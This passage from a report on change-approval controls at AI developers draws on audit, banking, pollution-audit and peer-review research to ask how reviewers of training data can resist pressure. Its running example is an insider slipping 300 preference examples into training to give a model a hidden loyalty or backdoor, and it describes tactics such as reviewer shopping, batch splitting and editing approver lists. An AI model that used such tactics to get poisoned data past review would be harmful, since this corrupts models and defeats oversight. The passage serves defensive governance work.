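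*Internal audit reporting lines, fraud risk decomposition, and assessments of fraud risk* (Norman, Rose and Rose, 2010) found that internal auditors reported lower levels of fraud risk to the board's audit committee than to management. The study compared the assessments of 172 experienced internal auditors when reporting to management and when reporting to the committee, at different levels of underlying risk. The auditors felt more personally threatened when they had to report high risk to the committee. Supporters of having auditors report to the committee had expected them to report higher levels of risk there than to management.

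One likely explanation is that reporting a high rating to the committee means accusing managers over their heads, whereas reporting it to management only warns them privately. The auditor must still work with those managers afterwards. Norman and colleagues also regard the committee as a source of threats to independence, so some of the pressure may come from there too. The new reporting line was meant to lower P, the price of objecting in the earlier inequality, but it raised it.

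The experiment measured assessments under controlled conditions and did not follow real frauds. A lower rating also still gives the committee some warning, which may be more than it would get if management kept the warning to itself. But the result is a problem for any plan that only gives approvers a route to the board. An approver who can write to a director about the 300 preference examples may still tone down the message if their tasks, pay and daily working relationships depend on the head of post-training.

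### Three lines in a bank

Banks separate checking into three layers, known as the three-lines model. The first line is traders, lenders and other business staff, who manage the risks of their own work. The second is risk managers and compliance staff, who set limits and challenge the first. The third is internal audit, which examines whether the other two are doing their jobs. At an AI developer, the post-training team would be the first line, a separate team that vetted training data would be the second, and internal audit would be the third. A teammate who carefully reviews and approves a colleague's examples is still part of the first line.

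American bank regulators gave the clearest statement of what the second line must be able to do. In April 2011, the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued guidance on the risks of using mathematical models. The Federal Reserve's version is known as SR 11-7. Its guiding principle was "effective challenge", meaning critical analysis by objective, informed people who can identify a model's limitations and bring about appropriate changes.

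SR 11-7 made effective challenge depend on competence, incentives and influence. Competence means knowing enough to find what is wrong. Incentives to challenge are stronger when the challenger is more separate from the model's developers, and when pay and company culture reward criticism. Influence comes from explicit authority, standing in the organization and support from senior managers. These closely match the three conditions an approver must meet to stop a bad change.

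### The London Whale

JPMorgan Chase had a second line, and SR 11-7 was in force, when the bank lost more than $6 billion in 2012 on credit derivatives, which are contracts whose value depends on whether borrowers repay. Its Chief Investment Office traded them in London, and other traders nicknamed the man behind the enormous positions the London Whale.

In January 2013, the bank's own task force reported that at least some of the risk managers assigned to the office did not consider themselves sufficiently independent of its business. They did not feel empowered to ask hard questions, criticize trading strategies or take their concerns effectively to the bank's central risk managers. The office's risk committee met infrequently, and nobody from outside the office regularly attended. Two months later, a Senate subcommittee reported more than 330 breaches of the office's risk limits in the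 first four months of 2012. Staff largely ignored the breaches or responded by raising the limits.

The office also got a bad change through a formal approval process. The office had been exceeding its limit on value at risk, an estimate of how much a portfolio could lose on a bad day. One of its analysts built a new model to calculate the figure, and a separate Model Review Group had to approve it. The task force found that the office pressed the group to hurry. It also found some evidence that the group sped up its review as a result, and may have been more willing to overlook flaws.

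The Model Review Group approved the model in January 2012, and the office's reported risk fell by about half. The model ran on spreadsheets that staff updated by copying and pasting. One formula divided by the sum of two rates instead of their average, which is half as large, so it probably understated volatility by a factor of two. The group was outside the office and would probably have met a high level of independence on ISO's scale. It had the expertise to find the flaws and had noticed some of them, but the people who wanted the model could still hurry the group.

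The task force also had an independence problem, because a senior JPMorgan executive led it. Gandel (2013), in *JPMorgan’s London Whale review*, pointed out that its views on the responsibility of the chief executive, Jamie Dimon, were "consistent with the conclusions he himself has reached", and thought this might well be flattery. The task force may have judged Dimon correctly, but readers cannot tell from a report by his subordinates. Its findings about the risk staff are more credible because they embarrassed the bank.

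### What replaced SR 11-7

American regulators withdrew SR 11-7 on April 17, 2026. The replacement, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), keeps effective challenge and defines it similarly. The people who perform it need appropriate expertise, enough independence to stay objective, and the standing and influence to bring about change. The definition no longer lists incentives separately, but the guidance still mentions conflicts of interest between the reporting lines of developers and validators (the staff who test whether a model works).

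The revision is softer in other ways. The regulators will not criticize a bank merely for departing from the guidance, although they can still act against unsafe practices or violations of law. A bank with an urgent business need may use a model before validation is complete if it pays more attention to the model's limitations and considers extra controls. The guidance also attributes the quality of validation to the rigor and effectiveness of the review "rather than" to organizational structure.

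The London Whale case only partly supports that last point. The Model Review Group was organizationally separate and still let a flawed model through, so separation was not sufficient. But the risk managers inside the investment office linked their reluctance to ask hard questions to their lack of independence from the office. Structure partly determines how rigorous a review is, because a reviewer who depends on the author has less reason to look hard.

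Neither version would have governed the 300 preference examples. Both address banks, and the new one excludes generative AI and AI agents because the regulators consider them novel and rapidly changing. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), a bulletin issued the same day, said that the regulators planned to ask for public comment on banks' use of AI. In September, Harker (2026) argued in *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI* that examiners could use their existing tools. In November, Newsroom America reported that the OCC had issued a framework to help examiners review banks' use of "super intelligence". The framework set no new expectations for banks.

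### What approvers could borrow from auditors

Board control over pay and dismissal could also work for change approval, but only for a few people. A board cannot set the pay of every engineer who approves a colleague's edit, but it could do so for the head of a designated group that must approve sensitive changes, such as new preference data or edits to the system prompt. The London Whale and the experiment by Norman and colleagues both suggest that such a group would need to have its own managers and work separately day to day, as well as report to the board.

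Rotating approvers should be easier than rotating audit firms, since a new firm must learn an entire business. An AI developer with a dozen qualified approvers can assign them at random. It could also borrow the 12-month rule and bar people from approving work on a project they recently left, or from joining a team whose changes they recently reviewed.

Financial interests are harder to remove. The SEC does not let auditors own shares in their clients, but AI developers pay their staff largely in shares, and a delayed release could cost an approver more than a year's salary. The company could pay designated approvers in cash, though it would have to pay a lot to attract good people. A company can easily write a ban on coercion into its policy, but unlike section 303, the policy would not have the force of federal law, and its enforcement would depend on the same leadership that may be applying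 the pressure.

One remedy that Moore and colleagues propose, and that would be easy to adopt, is for auditors to make their own assessments instead of ratifying the client's. An approver could similarly write down what a set of preference examples would teach a model before reading the author's explanation, and then compare the two. Part of the approver's job would then be making a proposal instead of accepting one, and Diekmann and colleagues found that people were more careful when making proposals.

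Auditors and approvers differ most in timing and volume. Auditors mostly test a sample of transactions that have already happened. Approvers decide before a change takes effect, and a busy engineer may make many such decisions a day. If auditors re-examine a random 5% of approved changes, they have only a 5% chance of selecting any particular change, so they will probably miss a single bad batch of examples. If an approver has approved 20 bad changes, the chance that the sample includes at least one is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. Sampling is therefore much better at exposing an approver's bad habits than at stopping a single act of sabotage.

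Audits can still deter approvers from passing bad changes. The approver in the earlier example, for whom refusing a manager was as bad as losing six months' pay, would refuse only if the chance of exposure exceeded about 21%. If that chance is 5% without any audit, and auditors recognize 60% of the bad changes they re-examine, they would have to re-examine about 28% of changes before the approver would refuse. A company is unlikely to re-examine that share of all edits, but it could do so for the few kinds of change that might give a model a secret loyalty.

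Auditors also have two aids that approvers lack. First, they concentrate on errors large enough to matter to investors, often starting from a threshold of about 5% of pre-tax profit. Size is a much worse guide for training data, where 250 documents were enough to plant a backdoor. Second, auditors compare accounts with detailed accounting standards that their clients did not write. An approver has no equivalent unless the company has committed to a specific description of how its model should behave. Without one, an approver who objects to a tilt in the preference examples is only disagreeing with a manager about what the product should do.

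Releasing a new model is the decision most like an audit. Companies release models far less often than they edit data, they can allow days or weeks for the decision, and someone must approve the model before the public relies on it. An auditor gives an opinion on a whole year's accounts before investors use them, and can refuse to give a clean opinion. A release approver with an auditor's protections could hold back a finished model without approving each of the thousands of edits behind it. But that approver would be looking for a hidden loyalty in the trained model, where it is much harder to find than in the 300 examples that put it there.

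## Who chooses the reviewer

A listed company's audit committee appoints one audit firm for a whole year, but an AI developer needs an approver for every edit to its training data, settings and system prompts. It usually lets its engineers choose the approver or has software assign one. Approvers differ in how carefully they read and how readily they refuse, so whoever chooses the approver can often control the result. Reviewer shopping is when an author looks for an approver who is likely to consent.

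### Four ways to assign a reviewer

The simplest method is to let the author choose the reviewer. Whoever wrote the 300 preference examples knows which colleagues understand the data and which are free, so an honest author will often choose well, but a dishonest one can use the same knowledge to find the least careful colleague. Even an honest author in a hurry may start choosing whoever answers fastest, who is probably not the most careful reader.

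A manager can instead list owners for each part of the repository and require one of them to approve any edit there. Owners know the material, and the author can no longer pick a friend on another team. But the author can still choose among the owners unless the reviewer is assigned some other way, and the manager who writes the list decides who can refuse. A head of post-training who wants the examples included could name owners who won't object.

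Some companies use a tool that recommends reviewers, typically people who have recently written or reviewed nearby files. These people know the code, but they tend to be the author's closest collaborators. Two engineers who always approve each other's work will keep appearing in each other's recommendations. Whoever configures the tool can also influence the recommendations, as can the author by choosing which files to change.

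A rota or a lottery takes the choice away from both the author and the manager. An author can easily beat a published rota by waiting for a lenient approver's week. A lottery held after submission prevents this, but it may select someone who knows little about preference data. *Building a Culture of Security and Reliability*, a chapter by Google engineers (Adkins, Valchev and colleagues), advises letting reviewers decline or redirect a review when they lack the context to judge it. That is sensible, but an author could press an unwelcome reviewer to decline, so the system should record the reason and draw the replacement itself.

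### Twelve reviewers, three of them lenient

Suppose 12 people are qualified to approve a change. Three of them will approve anything, and the other nine would reject this change. An author who knows which three they are and can choose the reviewer will always get the change approved. If the system draws one reviewer at random, the author succeeds 25% of the time. If it draws two and both must approve, the chance is 3/12 × 2/11, or 4.5%.

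These figures are for a single attempt. If the author can resubmit after each refusal and get a new random draw, the chance that at least one of four attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.75⁴, or 68%.

| How the reviewer is chosen | One attempt | Four attempts with fresh draws |
|---|---|---|
| The author chooses | 100% | 100% |
| One random reviewer | 25% | 68% |
| Two random reviewers, both must consent | 4.5% | 17% |

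Real reviewers are less reliable than these nine, and retries then remove most of the benefit of choosing reviewers at random. If each of the nine blocked the change only 48% of the time, as the reviewers did in the earlier model, it would get past one random reviewer 64% of the time on the first attempt and 98% of the time within four attempts. With two random reviewers, it would still get past both within four attempts 88% of the time.

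A refused change that is resubmitted should therefore go back to the reviewer who refused it, or to someone with authority to settle the dispute, along with the first reviewer's reasons. The same should apply to withdrawn changes, or an author who dislikes the assigned reviewer will cancel before that reviewer answers. Snowflake's *Multi-party Approval*, the manual for a cloud data company's approval system, describes a system in which a single rejection ends a request immediately and the requester can cancel a pending request at any time. To prevent reviewer shopping, a company would have to link each new request to any earlier one for the same change.

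That link is hard to make for training data. Software can recognize an identical file, but an author can reword the examples or split the 300 into ten batches of 30. If each batch goes to a separately drawn reviewer, there is a 94% chance that at least one batch passes review on the first attempt, and on average 75 of the 300 examples pass. Grouping edits by origin would help, because everything one script generated would then go to the same reviewer.

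### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The best evidence on taking the choice of reviewer away from the people under review comes from pollution audits of factories. Since 1996, the Indian state of Gujarat has required plants with high pollution potential to submit a yearly audit. Auditors visit in three seasons, measure emissions and report to the state regulator. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor, under rules that were strict on paper. Audit teams needed recertification every two years, no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and the regulator could decertify an auditor for inaccurate reports. Plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees on average, but a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind, would have cost about 40,000, so some auditors were evidently not taking all the readings.

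Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, report a two-year experiment that they ran with the regulator in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat. It covered 473 plants. They randomly selected 233 for a new arrangement and left the other 240 under the old one. The new arrangement had four parts:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
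- A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
- Staff from independent engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the readings. Duflo and colleagues call these visits back-checks.
- In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how closely their readings matched the back-checks, and ranged from 35,000 to 52,500 rupees per audit.

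Near the end, the colleges also made surprise visits to a sample of the plants under the old arrangement. About 29% of the auditors' readings there falsely showed pollution within the legal limit. The pattern was clearest for airborne particles. Auditors put 73% of plants just below the limit, at 75% to 100% of it, while the colleges found only 19% in that range. Auditors reported 7% of plants over the limit, and the colleges found 59%.

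The new arrangement cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. Some continued, since 39% of particle readings still fell just below the limit, compared with 14% in the back-checks. Some audit firms worked under both arrangements at the same time and reported higher pollution at the plants they audited under the new one. The improvement therefore did not depend on finding more honest auditors.

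Plants under the new arrangement also polluted less, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations about six months after the last audits. The reduction came mostly from water pollution and from the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the legal limit barely changed. A few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group account for part of the difference, and limiting their influence reduces the estimate to between 0.11 and 0.14. The regulator kept its harshest penalties, such as cutting off a plant's electricity, mainly for extreme violations, so the worst polluters had the most to fear from an accurate report. Accurate reports seem to have changed behavior mainly where the regulator was likely to act on them.

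### Which part of the reform worked

Every plant in the new arrangement got the same package, so the experiment can measure the effect of the whole package but not of each part. Duflo and colleagues have weaker evidence about accuracy pay and back-checks, but none that isolates the random assignment of auditors. Reported pollution jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations at the start of the second year, just as accuracy pay began. There are also tentative signs that auditors reported more accurately at plants under the old arrangement after a recent back-check on one of their clients.

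They argue that the parts depend on one another. If plants can still choose their auditors, a reputation for leniency brings in business even when some readings are rechecked. If nobody checks the readings, a plant can bribe a randomly assigned auditor. If the fee is too low to cover the work, the auditor has to skip some of it. An AI developer that assigned approvers by lottery, but didn't re-examine any approvals or give approvers enough time to do the job, should not expect an 80% fall in bad approvals.

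A reform in Italy gives better evidence about the appointment method itself. Vannutelli (2022), in *From Lapdogs to Watchdogs*, studied the auditors who review municipal budgets. Mayors chose them until a 2011 reform introduced a random draw, which took effect in each town when its auditor's term expired, between 2012 and 2015. Vannutelli compared towns that had switched with towns that had not yet switched. The share of auditors reappointed for a second term fell from 57% to 1%, and the share who lived in the town they audited fell from 31% to less than 1%. Towns increased their debt repayments by 9% and their net budget surplus by 8%.

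These figures measure financial discipline, so they are only indirect evidence that the audits became more honest. The reform also brought in many new auditors, but they cannot fully explain the improvement, because it also appeared in larger towns, which could draw only from experienced municipal auditors. The effects were larger where mayors were most likely to have captured their auditors before the reform. They also increased with the auditor's expertise, which Vannutelli interprets as a possible trade-off between bias and information.

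### Capping the odds in academic peer review

Computer scientists have measured one version of that trade-off. Large AI conferences must match thousands of papers with reviewers. Their software typically gives each pair of reviewer and paper a similarity score, based on the reviewer's past work and bids for papers, and then finds the assignment with the highest total score. A reviewer who has made a deal with an author can bid strategically to get that author's paper.

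Jecmen, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Mitigating Manipulation in Peer Review via Randomized Reviewer Assignments*, simulated how a reviewer could manipulate bids to get assigned a chosen paper, using data reconstructed from a 2018 conference with 2,435 reviewers and 911 papers. A reviewer who was the eighth-best match for a paper would never have received it without bidding, but could guarantee getting it by bidding for it and against all the others.

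Their remedy caps the probability that any reviewer gets any paper. Let S be the similarity score for a pair and F the probability of assigning that pair. The algorithm chooses the values of F that make the sum of S × F over all pairs as large as possible, subject to three limits:

1. No F exceeds the cap.
2. Each paper gets the required number of reviewers.
3. No reviewer gets too many papers.

A lottery then draws an assignment that respects those probabilities. With each reviewer's chance of getting any given paper capped at 50%, a corrupt reviewer could get the paper they wanted at most half the time. The assignment kept 90.8% of the maximum total similarity, which measures how well the conference matched reviewers to papers.

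Similarity is only a proxy for review quality. Jecmen and colleagues also note that nobody can measure how much manipulation the cap prevents at a real conference, because nobody knows which reviewers were cheating. The cap also does not stop an author and a reviewer from making a deal after the draw.

Their second result is more relevant to shared reporting lines. The algorithm can keep closely associated reviewers, such as those from one institution, off the same paper. When they sorted reviewers at random into groups of 15 and allowed at most one from each group on a paper, match quality fell no further. An AI developer could group its approvers by manager and require two from different groups. In a large pool, this might sacrifice very little expertise.

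Random assignment also makes lenient approvers easier to spot. *A One-Size-Fits-All Approach to Improving Randomness in Paper Assignment* (2023) cites a method that uses the randomness in assignments to evaluate other assignment policies.

The same logic applies to approvers. If a lottery assigns the changes, and three approvers approve nearly everything while the others refuse one change in twenty, the difference cannot be because the three received better changes. *A One-Size-Fits-All Approach to Improving Randomness in Paper Assignment* also describes assignments that avoid short cycles, in which two reviewers handle each other's papers and can trade favors. A developer could bar an engineer from approving the work of someone who had just approved theirs.

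### Control of the approver list

People who lose the choice of reviewer may try to win it back. Vannutelli reports that Italy's large municipalities regained the power to appoint the head of their audit committees in 2019, during negotiations with the national government. Gujarat instead extended random assignment of auditors across the state in 2015. According to *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a case study by the research network J-PAL, software now picks the auditors at random, so neither auditors nor regulators decide who audits a plant. India's Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change (2025) has since issued national rules that require random assignment. However, the rules leave audit fees to later guidelines, and two other clauses still mention audits assigned by the company behind a project.

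At an AI developer, someone with an administrator's account may need only a few minutes to regain control over the choice of reviewer. If three people in a pool of 12 are lenient, adding three more lenient people raises the chance of drawing one from 25% to 40%, and the chance of drawing two from 4.5% to 14%. An administrator might also switch the rule off, merge the change and switch the rule back on, or move the files to a folder that the rule doesn't cover.

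The remedy is to require approval for changes to the approval rule itself. Snowflake does this by requiring every approval policy to include a "self-protecting rule", which covers changes to the policy and its list of approvers. The rule also covers single sign-on settings, because someone who controls logins could pose as an approver. Nobody can delete an approver's account while the policy is active, and resetting an approver's password or changing their email address requires approval.

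By default, Snowflake requires two approvals for a protected action and counts the requester's own approval if the requester is on the approver list, so one other person is enough. If a company lowered the minimum to one and still counted the requester's approval, a listed approver could act alone. Snowflake recommends requiring at least two approvals for every rule, and making the requirement for changing the policy at least as strict as any other. A policy change also applies to requests that are already waiting. An AI developer worried about people editing the approver list might instead decide each change under the list in force when the author submitted it.

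Exceptions to review need similar care. Adkins and colleagues write that no one should escape review because of seniority, and that code owners need review like everyone else. For emergencies, they suggest a standing group that can grant exceptions quickly and flag each one for follow-up. Snowflake's customers must request emergency access from its support staff through a formal ticket. That puts the override outside the customer's reporting line, although a supplier may be reluctant to refuse a customer's chief executive.

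A self-protecting rule stops a lone administrator but is much weaker against an executive who can instruct both the administrator and the people who must approve the edit. The factories in Gujarat and the mayors in Italy did not run the lotteries themselves. A lottery that the chief executive controls is closer to a factory drawing its own auditor. Developers that choose their own outside evaluators have a similar problem. For the most sensitive changes, someone outside that executive's control would need to hold the list, or at least receive automatic notice of every edit to it.

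### When only three people understand the work

If a lottery must draw k reviewers for each change and no one may have more than probability q of being drawn, the pool must contain at least k/q people. One of the small conferences that Jecmen and colleagues tested had 24 reviewers and needed three per paper. A 10% cap was impossible there because, even if every reviewer had the full 10% chance, a paper would get only 2.4 reviewers on average.

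Many teams at an AI developer are much smaller. If only three people understand a reward configuration and one of them is the author, the lottery selects one of the other two at random. If one of those two is lenient, a bad change has at least a 50% chance of passing. Requiring both to approve removes the luck, but both work with the author every day and may be reluctant to object.

One compromise is to pair a specialist with an outsider drawn at random from a larger group in other reporting lines. On the earlier figures, the outsider would block 36% of ordered changes even if the specialist approved everything. That protection is modest, and it shrinks if the outsider defers to the specialist.

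The company can also enlarge the pool of eligible reviewers. Adkins and colleagues suggest an apprenticeship in which a new reviewer and an experienced one review the same changes. If one reviewer is lenient, going from two eligible reviewers to four would cut the chance of drawing that person from 50% to 25%. But training takes months, and the newest and most consequential techniques are likely to be the ones the fewest people understand. Until more people learn them, the available approvers will be colleagues who have to keep working with the author after refusing a change.

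## Pressure to approve in small teams

Reviewers sometimes approve changes they have doubts about. Suppose a teammate reviewing 300 preference examples suspects that something is wrong with them. The teammate may still approve them because the head of post-training wants them included, two colleagues have already said they look fine, the author is about to review the teammate's own work, the training run starts tonight, or a second approver is reading the same file. These pressures work in different ways, so a remedy for one can leave the others in place.

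### Orders from a superior

The best-known evidence on obedience comes from Stanley Milgram's experiments at Yale in the early 1960s. An experimenter told each participant to give another person stronger and stronger electric shocks for mistakes in a memory test. The other person was an actor and the shocks were fake. In a standard version, 26 of 40 participants continued to the maximum of 450 volts.

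In one of Milgram's later variations, two actors shared the participant's job. One refused to continue after 150 volts and the other after 210, and 36 of the 40 participants then stopped before the end. In another, two experimenters gave opposite orders at 150 volts, and none of the 20 participants reached the maximum. In a third, the participant was one step removed from the act, as is an approver who approves a colleague's file. Someone else pressed the switch while the participant did a supporting task, and 37 of 40 stayed to the end.

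Later work complicates these results. Jerry Burger's 2009 partial replication stopped everyone at 150 volts for ethical reasons, when 70% of participants were ready to continue. Among those who had watched one actor refuse at 90 volts, the figure was 63%, which was not a statistically significant difference. A single early objector may therefore reduce obedience much less than Milgram's two did. In 2019, Gina Perry and colleagues reported from Milgram's records that participants who believed the shocks were real were more likely to stop. His headline figure therefore probably overstates how many people will knowingly do serious harm on command.

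Charles Hofling and colleagues tested obedience at work in 1966. A stranger calling himself Dr. Smith telephoned 22 nurses on duty and told each to give a patient 20 milligrams of a drug called Astroten. The drug was a harmless placebo, but its label gave 10 milligrams as the maximum daily dose, and hospital rules forbade taking such orders by telephone. Twenty-one nurses set out to give the dose before an observer stopped them. When the researchers described the same situation to 12 other nurses, 10 said they would refuse. A company should therefore not rely much on surveys that ask its engineers whether they would reject a suspicious order.

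Steven Rank and Cardell Jacobson got nearly the opposite result in 1977. In their study, a caller using the name of a doctor on the hospital's staff ordered an overdose of Valium, a drug the nurses knew well. The nurses could consult colleagues, and only 2 of 18 were ready to give the drug as ordered. Because several conditions changed at once, the study cannot separate the effect of knowing the drug from that of being able to ask someone. Both plausibly helped, and an AI developer can control both. An approver reviewing an unfamiliar reward configuration alone at night is much closer to Hofling's nurses than to Rank and Jacobson's.

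### One ally

Solomon Asch's experiments in the 1950s tested pressure from peers, with no superior involved. A participant sat in a group and said which of three lines matched a fourth. The others were actors, who on some rounds all gave the same wrong answer. Participants went along with them about a third of the time, although people who did the task alone hardly ever made a mistake. If one actor answered correctly, participants gave the majority's wrong answer only about a quarter as often. When that actor joined the majority partway through, most of this reduction disappeared. Participants who wrote their answers privately conformed much less.

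The size of the effect varies widely. In 1980, Perrin and Spencer repeated Asch's experiment with British students of engineering, mathematics and chemistry, and found one conforming answer in 396 trials. In a Swiss replication published in 2023, Franzen and Mader found an error rate of 33%, close to Asch's, and it was still 25% when they paid participants for correct answers. An approver deciding whether 300 harmless-looking examples bias a model has much less clear evidence than someone comparing lines, so colleagues' opinions probably carry more weight.

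Asch's results support an easy adjustment to review software. When a change needs two approvers, the software could hide each verdict until both have answered, so that neither approver follows the other's approval or has to contradict it in public. The second approver can also only serve as an ally if he or she might really object. Two teammates who both expect the head of post-training to prevail give each other little support.

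### Partners who profit together

A second person can also become a partner in wrongdoing. In *The collaborative roots of corruption*, Weisel and Shalvi (2015) had pairs play a dice game. Player A rolled a die in private and reported the number, and player B, having seen A's report, did the same. If the two reports matched, each player earned that number of euros; otherwise, neither earned anything. Honest pairs would match in 16.7% of rounds, but the 20 pairs in the experiment reported matches in 81.5%. People who played both roles alone reported matches in 55%.

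Player B resembles an approver, since neither player is paid unless B reports a match. Half of the B players reported a match in all 20 rounds, including all five whose partner reported a six every time but only five of the other 15. This suggests that B players took a partner's blatant lying as permission to lie themselves.

Reported matches fell sharply, to about 42%, when B earned one euro per round whatever the dice showed, and fixing A's pay instead had a similar effect. This supports paying approvers the same whether or not a change ships. It is only a partial remedy, because B players with nothing to gain still reported more than twice as many matches as honest play would produce.

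Weisel and Shalvi found similar levels of lying when they repeated the two main versions in the United Kingdom. Wouda, Bijlstra and colleagues (2017) repeated the main version independently in *The collaborative roots of corruption?*. They found the same pattern but a smaller effect, according to *Cost-free charity facilitates dishonesty in a dice-rolling experiment*. The broadest check is *Collaborative Dishonesty*, a meta-analysis by Leib, Köbis and colleagues (2021) of 123 experimental treatments with 10,923 participants. People lied more when their partners lied and as a task went on. They lied less in field studies than in laboratories, and less when lying hurt third parties.

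### Two officials and a bribe

The dice game has no real approval step, but Schickora (2011), in *Bringing the Four-Eyes-Principle to the Lab*, built one into a bribery game with 192 participants. A briber could send an official up to 12 units of money, which the experimenter tripled. The official could reject the bribe, keep it and do nothing, or keep it and spend 4 units on a favor worth 16 to the briber. Each favor cost the public 24 units, taken from other participants' earnings or from a donation to Doctors Without Borders.

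In the four-eyes version, two officials had to agree. They first chose separately. If they disagreed, they saw each other's choice and chose again. If they still disagreed, they could exchange messages for one minute. If that failed too, the deal was blocked, so either official could veto it.

Lone officials completed 25% of the possible deals. Pairs completed 47% when each official received a full bribe, and 42% when they split one. If two officials had decided independently, each with a 25% chance of agreeing, only about 6% of deals would have succeeded. If the second official had always copied the first, the rate would have stayed at 25%. The pairs exceeded both rates, so working together must have changed how the officials behaved. Schickora concludes from their messages that arguments about profit crowded out concern for others.

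The game differs from a workplace in important ways. The instructions used neutral language, nobody risked punishment, and both officials gained from the deal. A deal also failed if an official kept the bribe and did nothing in return, so pairs may have completed more deals partly because they were better at maintaining a profitable relationship. The experiment still shows that a veto can be worthless when both people who hold it benefit from consenting. Two engineers are in that position if a release will raise the value of their shares.

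Another test of the four-eyes principle, *Do two bribe less than one?* (Bodenschatz and Irlenbusch, 2019), had less discouraging results. It put the second person on the briber's side instead, which made no difference in a single round but reduced bribes when the game was repeated. Lambsdorff's *Preventing Corruption by Promoting Trust* gives the four-eyes principle as an example of standard anti-corruption practices that critics have called costly, ineffective or even counterproductive. On this evidence, a company shouldn't assume that a second signature reduces collusion, because the effect depends on what the second signer stands to gain and whether anyone will check.

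### Reviewing the person who reviews you

Leniency can earn goodwill even when engineers aren't trading favors by approving each other's changes. Karg, Kim and colleagues (2022) gave participants a chance to cheat for money and assigned each one a leader who could check their report. Participants saw leaders who checked less often as more moral, trustworthy and competent, felt closer to them, and trusted them with more money in a later game. Lenient leaders gained this advantage when the cheating benefited both sides, but not when it came at the leader's expense.

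Strict review can cause conflict between reviewers and authors, which Google has studied from the author's side. *Predicting Developers' Negative Feelings about Code Review* (Egelman, Murphy-Hill and colleagues, 2020) surveyed 1,317 Google developers about "pushback", defined as an author's perception of unnecessary personal conflict while a reviewer blocks a change. Most developers were satisfied with code review, but 57% had some kind of bad experience at least once a quarter. Authors reported personal conflict in only about 2% of changes.

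Conflict between authors and reviewers was rare but had lasting effects. In interviews, some authors said they stopped sending changes to the reviewer they had clashed with, or avoided projects where they would have to work together again. Others added a manager or team lead to the review. Where authors choose their reviewers, strict reviewers will therefore tend to see fewer changes and may never see the most objectionable ones.

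Egelman and colleagues measured how authors felt about being blocked. How often reviewers give in to avoid a quarrel matters more for security, but the study did not measure it. It does mention that almost all code that Google engineers review is eventually merged. Reviewers usually ask for corrections and then approve. A reviewer who rejects a batch of 300 preference examples outright is therefore doing something unusual, and everyone on the team will notice.

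### Four minutes for a change

Time pressure mostly affects whether an approver notices a problem. In a small 1973 experiment, John Darley and Daniel Batson had 40 seminary students walk past a man slumped in a doorway on their way to give a talk. Of those with time to spare, 63% offered help, compared with 10% of those who thought they were late. Hurry may not make people dishonest, though. Shalvi, Eldar and Bereby-Meyer reported in 2012 that people under time pressure lied more about a die roll, but two preregistered replications published in 2020 did not find the effect.

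In the Google data that Egelman and colleagues used, reviewers spent a median of 4 minutes actively reviewing a change, and 14 seconds or less on the quickest tenth. More than a third of changes were under ten lines long, so a quick review is not necessarily careless. But an approver who spent the median 4 minutes on the 300 preference examples would have 0.8 seconds for each.

Authors also complain about delay. When Egelman and colleagues invited developers to submit examples of bad reviews, excessive delay was the most common problem, appearing in 68 of 210 submissions. An approver who wants a day to train a small test model on the examples under review is asking for what colleagues complain about most often. The company can help by setting a minimum review period for sensitive changes, so the approver doesn't have to ask for the delay.

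A deadline is harder to resist when senior leadership sets it. Adkins and colleagues imagine an engineer who discovers an intruder in the company's systems a week after the chief executive has told everyone that a big deal is critical to the company's future. Taking the systems offline would put the deal at risk. They say a healthy culture would encourage the engineer to report the intruder immediately. An approver who holds up an important release needs the same encouragement, preferably from someone who does not depend on the release.

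### Leaving it to the other checker

The Air Force staff who missed six live warheads in 2007 each relied on someone else's check. Researchers have measured the same problem better in hospitals. In a study published in 2021, Johanna Westbrook and colleagues watched 298 nurses give 5,140 doses of medicine to children. Hospital rules required two nurses to check 3,563 of the doses. The second nurse checked independently in only 1% of those cases. In 92.5%, the first nurse shared information that could influence the second, such as the result of a calculation.

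Mandatory double-checking was not significantly associated with fewer errors. Errors were less common when nurses double-checked without being required to. The study was observational, and nurses may have chosen to double-check when they were already being careful. Still, the 1% figure shows how easily a required second check turns into confirmation of the first.

If the author writes in the change description that the examples "improve helpfulness on product questions", the approver starts from that reading, so the author has the same influence as the first nurse. Using two approvers with different methods would help here too, because neither could assume that the other had made the same checks.

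### Hiding the author's name

Reviewers respond to the author as well as to the code. *The Pushback Effects of Race, Ethnicity, Gender, and Age in Code Review* (Murphy-Hill et al., 2022) found that the amount of pushback authors received at Google varied with all four characteristics. If reviewers also go easier on senior authors, hiding the author's name might help them judge the change itself.

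*Engineering Impacts of Anonymous Author Code Review*, by Murphy-Hill, Dicker and colleagues, describes a 2019 trial at Google in which 300 engineers reviewed 5,217 changes using a browser extension that hid authors' names. In ordinary reviews, they correctly guessed the author 77% of the time, usually from the part of the code or the kind of change. Most of Google's reviewers are on the author's team, so they know who is working on what. In reviews of coding style, for which Google draws reviewers at random from a large queue, they guessed correctly only 5% of the time.

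Anonymity did not significantly change how long reviews took, and engineers later reversed anonymously reviewed changes no more often than changes reviewed before or after the experiment. The clearest effect was in the reviewers' own accounts. Of 198 reviewers who described the main benefit of anonymity, a third said they reviewed more thoroughly because they could not rely on the author's expertise or standing. One admitted being more willing to approve a trusted author's work even without fully understanding it.

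Hiding the author's name does little to protect an approver from pressure when leadership wants the change. The approver can't see which engineer submitted the 300 examples, but the head of post-training can still mention to the approver that the examples are urgent. Private contact was common in the experiment even for ordinary changes, often because an author wanted to introduce a change or ask for a quick review. The author could also still see who the approver was. Hiding the approver's name would protect better against reprisals, but if only two people are eligible to approve the change, a manager has an even chance of guessing who refused.

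Approvers sometimes need the author's name. One reviewer in the experiment revealed it because the author was adding someone to the list of owners, and the reviewer had to know who. Reviewers revealed the name in only about 1% of cases, but Murphy-Hill and colleagues recommend keeping the option.

### How a stranger became an approver of xz

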